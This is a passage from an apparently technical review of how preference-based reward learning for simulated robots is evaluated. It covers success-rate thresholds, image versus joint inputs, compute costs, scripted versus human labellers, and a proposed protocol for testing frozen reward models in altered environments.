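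Success rates magnify small differences. Meta-World usually counts an attempt as successful if the object ends up within a set distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. With that threshold, a policy that always leaves the object 6 centimetres away scores 0%, while one that always leaves it 4 centimetres away scores 100%. A locomotion return would rise only slightly for a similarly small improvement, because it gives partial credit at every step. An increase of 0.2 in normalised return therefore doesn't indicate the same improvement in the reward model as an increase of 0.2 in success rate, and averaging the two gives a number with no clear meaning.

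### Images and joint readings

Switching from joint readings to images adds more difficulty on some tasks than on others. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiments with 500 labels, PEBBLE's score fell from 0.86 to 0.02 on Cheetah and from 0.56 to 0.23 on Quadruped. Percentage gains also look larger when the baseline score is low. On Walker with 500 labels, contrastive REED improved on PEBBLE about fivefold when learning from images, but by only about a fifth when learning from joint readings.

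Some image tasks leave little room for improvement. PEBBLE already averaged 0.88 on closing a drawer, and REED raised this to about 0.95. There was more room on opening a door, where PEBBLE averaged 0.23 and the better version of REED averaged 0.37.

The images also vary. Metcalf and colleagues used 50-by-50-pixel images, smaller than those in SURF's experiments, in colour for locomotion and in greyscale for manipulation. *UBP2* first passes images through DINOv2, a network that has already learned general visual features. Over five runs, it beat the methods without planning on Walker but did worse than them on Cheetah. A ranking based on joint readings may therefore not hold for a robot that relies on a camera.

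### Labels, steps and computing time

A method can save the teacher's time, the robot's time or the computer's time, but saving one may use more of another. Suppose two methods use 1,000 labels each and both end with 100% success after a million steps. One always fails until step 200,000 and always succeeds after that, while the other starts succeeding only at step 600,000. Their scores averaged over training are 80% and 40%. This gap reflects how many environment steps each method needed, since both used the same number of labels and produced equally good final policies.

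Run length also affects the comparison, because longer training can raise a final score without any new labels. Metcalf and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps on Walker, Cheetah and Button Press and for a million on the other two tasks. Bai and colleagues list a million steps.

The reported scores rarely account for computation. Metcalf and colleagues name extra computation as a limitation of REED, which on Walker trains its encoder for 20 epochs before each reward update. *UBP2* needs much more computation for each action while it is still collecting labels. For each real step, its planner considers 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, about 3,000 in total, and each sequence extends 7 or 11 steps into the future. This much planning may be worthwhile on a physical robot that wears out or can break things, but in a fast simulator, running more steps could take less computation.

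### A better policy with the same kind of reward model

*UBP2* shows most clearly why success rates cannot measure how well a reward model generalises. It fits its reward models with the ordinary preference loss, but adds a planner and a new rule for choosing which pairs to label. The planner predicts the outcomes of possible actions and gives a bonus to actions whose reward, next state or long-term value is uncertain. The learned policy replaces the planner once the labels run out, which is about halfway through the run on Sweep Into, with 25 labels every 2,500 steps and a budget of 5,000 labels.

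Average success over ten Meta-World tasks was 76.1% for *UBP2*, 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE. A version that planned without uncertainty bonuses and used ordinary query selection reached 62.6%. Planning by itself therefore gained little over MRN, and most of the improvement came from directing exploration and choosing pairs. Removing parts of the method one at a time gave:

| Version | Average success | Change |
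|---|---|---|
| Full *UBP2* | 76.1% | |
| Without the bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% | −0.6 |
| Without the bonus for uncertain values | 74.3% | −1.8 |
| Without the bonus for uncertain next states | 69.8% | −6.3 |
| Without the new query selection | 69.3% | −6.8 |

The bonus tied to the reward model contributed least, though these versions had only five runs each. Better exploration and queries may also have improved the reward model by providing more useful labels, but the experiments cannot show whether they did, because none froze the reward model and tested it with another learner.

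The printed query rule also differs from its description. It is supposed to favour pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, but the algorithm adds the mean and standard deviation of the predicted probabilities that the first segment wins. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.90, while a pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores at most 0.88. The rule can thus rank a pair for which the reward models give the same prediction above one for which their predictions differ. This might help by exposing confident mistakes, but it is not the same as seeking uncertainty.

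Two further experiments changed the planning but kept the same method of learning rewards. When the planner penalised uncertainty during evaluation instead of rewarding it, success fell from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open and from 36.4% to 6.4% on Sweep Into. Planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 lowered success on Sweep Into to 15.0%. Someone who saw only the success rates could easily blame the reward model for these failures.

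### Scripted and human teachers

Replacing a scripted teacher with people improves some results and worsens others. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that some baselines did better with scripted labels than with human ones on easy tasks such as locomotion. It also reports that people and the scripted teacher often disagreed. In a maze task, people considered the direction the robot was heading, which the scripted teacher missed. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found the opposite effect for one baseline, Preference Transformer combined with an offline learner called CQL, which performed much worse with scripted labels. The same reward model gave similar results with both kinds of label when combined with another learner, IQL.

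Luu and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher directly, running VOTP five times on each of seven datasets:

| Datasets | Scripted teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (3) | 93.4 | 86.5 |
| Meta-World (4) | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| All (7) | 78.6 | 75.5 |

Most of the drop came from one Walker dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The Hopper score rose slightly. The Meta-World labels came from four people who did not work in robotics, so the stable result on those tasks is encouraging. However, the scripted scores for Plate Slide and Sweep Into are identical, including the spread between runs, which may be a copying error.

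Even when people supply the labels, these scores measure agreement with the simulator's reward, as do Yuan and colleagues' scores for PrefMoE. This becomes a problem when people want something other than what that reward measures. In some comparisons in Cao and colleagues' user study, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A reward model that learned this preference correctly could score lower as a result.

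Bai and colleagues avoided the conflict by teaching behaviours for which the benchmark has no reward. Their agents learned a marching walk, a prowling run, a backflip and a high jump from 50 human queries each. The videos show that STAR can learn from people, but there is no score or competing method to establish whether it does so better than PEBBLE.

People can also learn to label in a way that suits the algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned a grid world's rules and rewards, practised judging clips by either summed reward or regret, and then labelled 50 pairs each. When the reward model also assumed regret, training in regret led to near-optimal policies more often than the control condition did. Training in summed reward, which is how a scripted oracle judges, gave comparatively poor results. The participants knew the true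 reward, which real teachers cannot look up, so the study shows what instruction can achieve under favourable conditions.

### A test of the reward model alone

McKinney and colleagues called for more evaluations that retrain policies from scratch. A fuller version of such a test would hold the labels and the policy learner constant and vary the environment:

1. Collect one set of segment pairs from several policies of different quality, label them once, and give every method the same pairs. Methods that use unlabelled data receive the same recordings.
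2. Train several reward models per method from different random starting weights, then freeze them.
3. Train several new policies on each frozen model, using the same algorithm and number of steps for all methods.
4. Repeat the training in changed environments, for example with a heavier robot, a more slippery floor, a new goal position or a different background.
5. Train reference policies on the true reward in every environment, and report the ratio for each reward model, including the worst.

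The references in step 5 keep a harder environment from being mistaken for a failure of the learned reward. If a heavy robot scores 450 with the learned reward and 500 with the true one, the ratio is 0.9, even if a normal robot could score 900. The changes to the environment should range from small to large and should not alter what the teacher wants, because labels from one environment cannot determine the reward of transitions that were impossible there.

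Training five policies on each of five reward models in each of four environments would take 100 policy runs per method and budget. That is a lot of compute, but with only one policy per reward model, researchers could not tell a bad reward from an unlucky training run. They could reduce the compute by first measuring preference accuracy on clips from the new policies and dropping reward models that fail this test.

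A first round with fixed labels would remove any advantage *UBP2* gets from choosing its own queries. In a second round, each method could collect its own labels before its reward model is frozen. The change in score between rounds would show how much the choice of data contributed.

*PrefO2O* (2026) covers part of the changed-environment step. It transfers preferences between tasks, including from Walker's standing and running tasks to its walking task, and also studies changes in dynamics and robot bodies. But standing and walking have different goals, so a poor result could reflect a change in what the teacher wants or a failure to generalise. A cleaner comparison would keep the walking task and change only the robot or the floor. If the labels came from humans, people would also have to compare clips of the new policies, because the simulator's reward might not match what they wanted.
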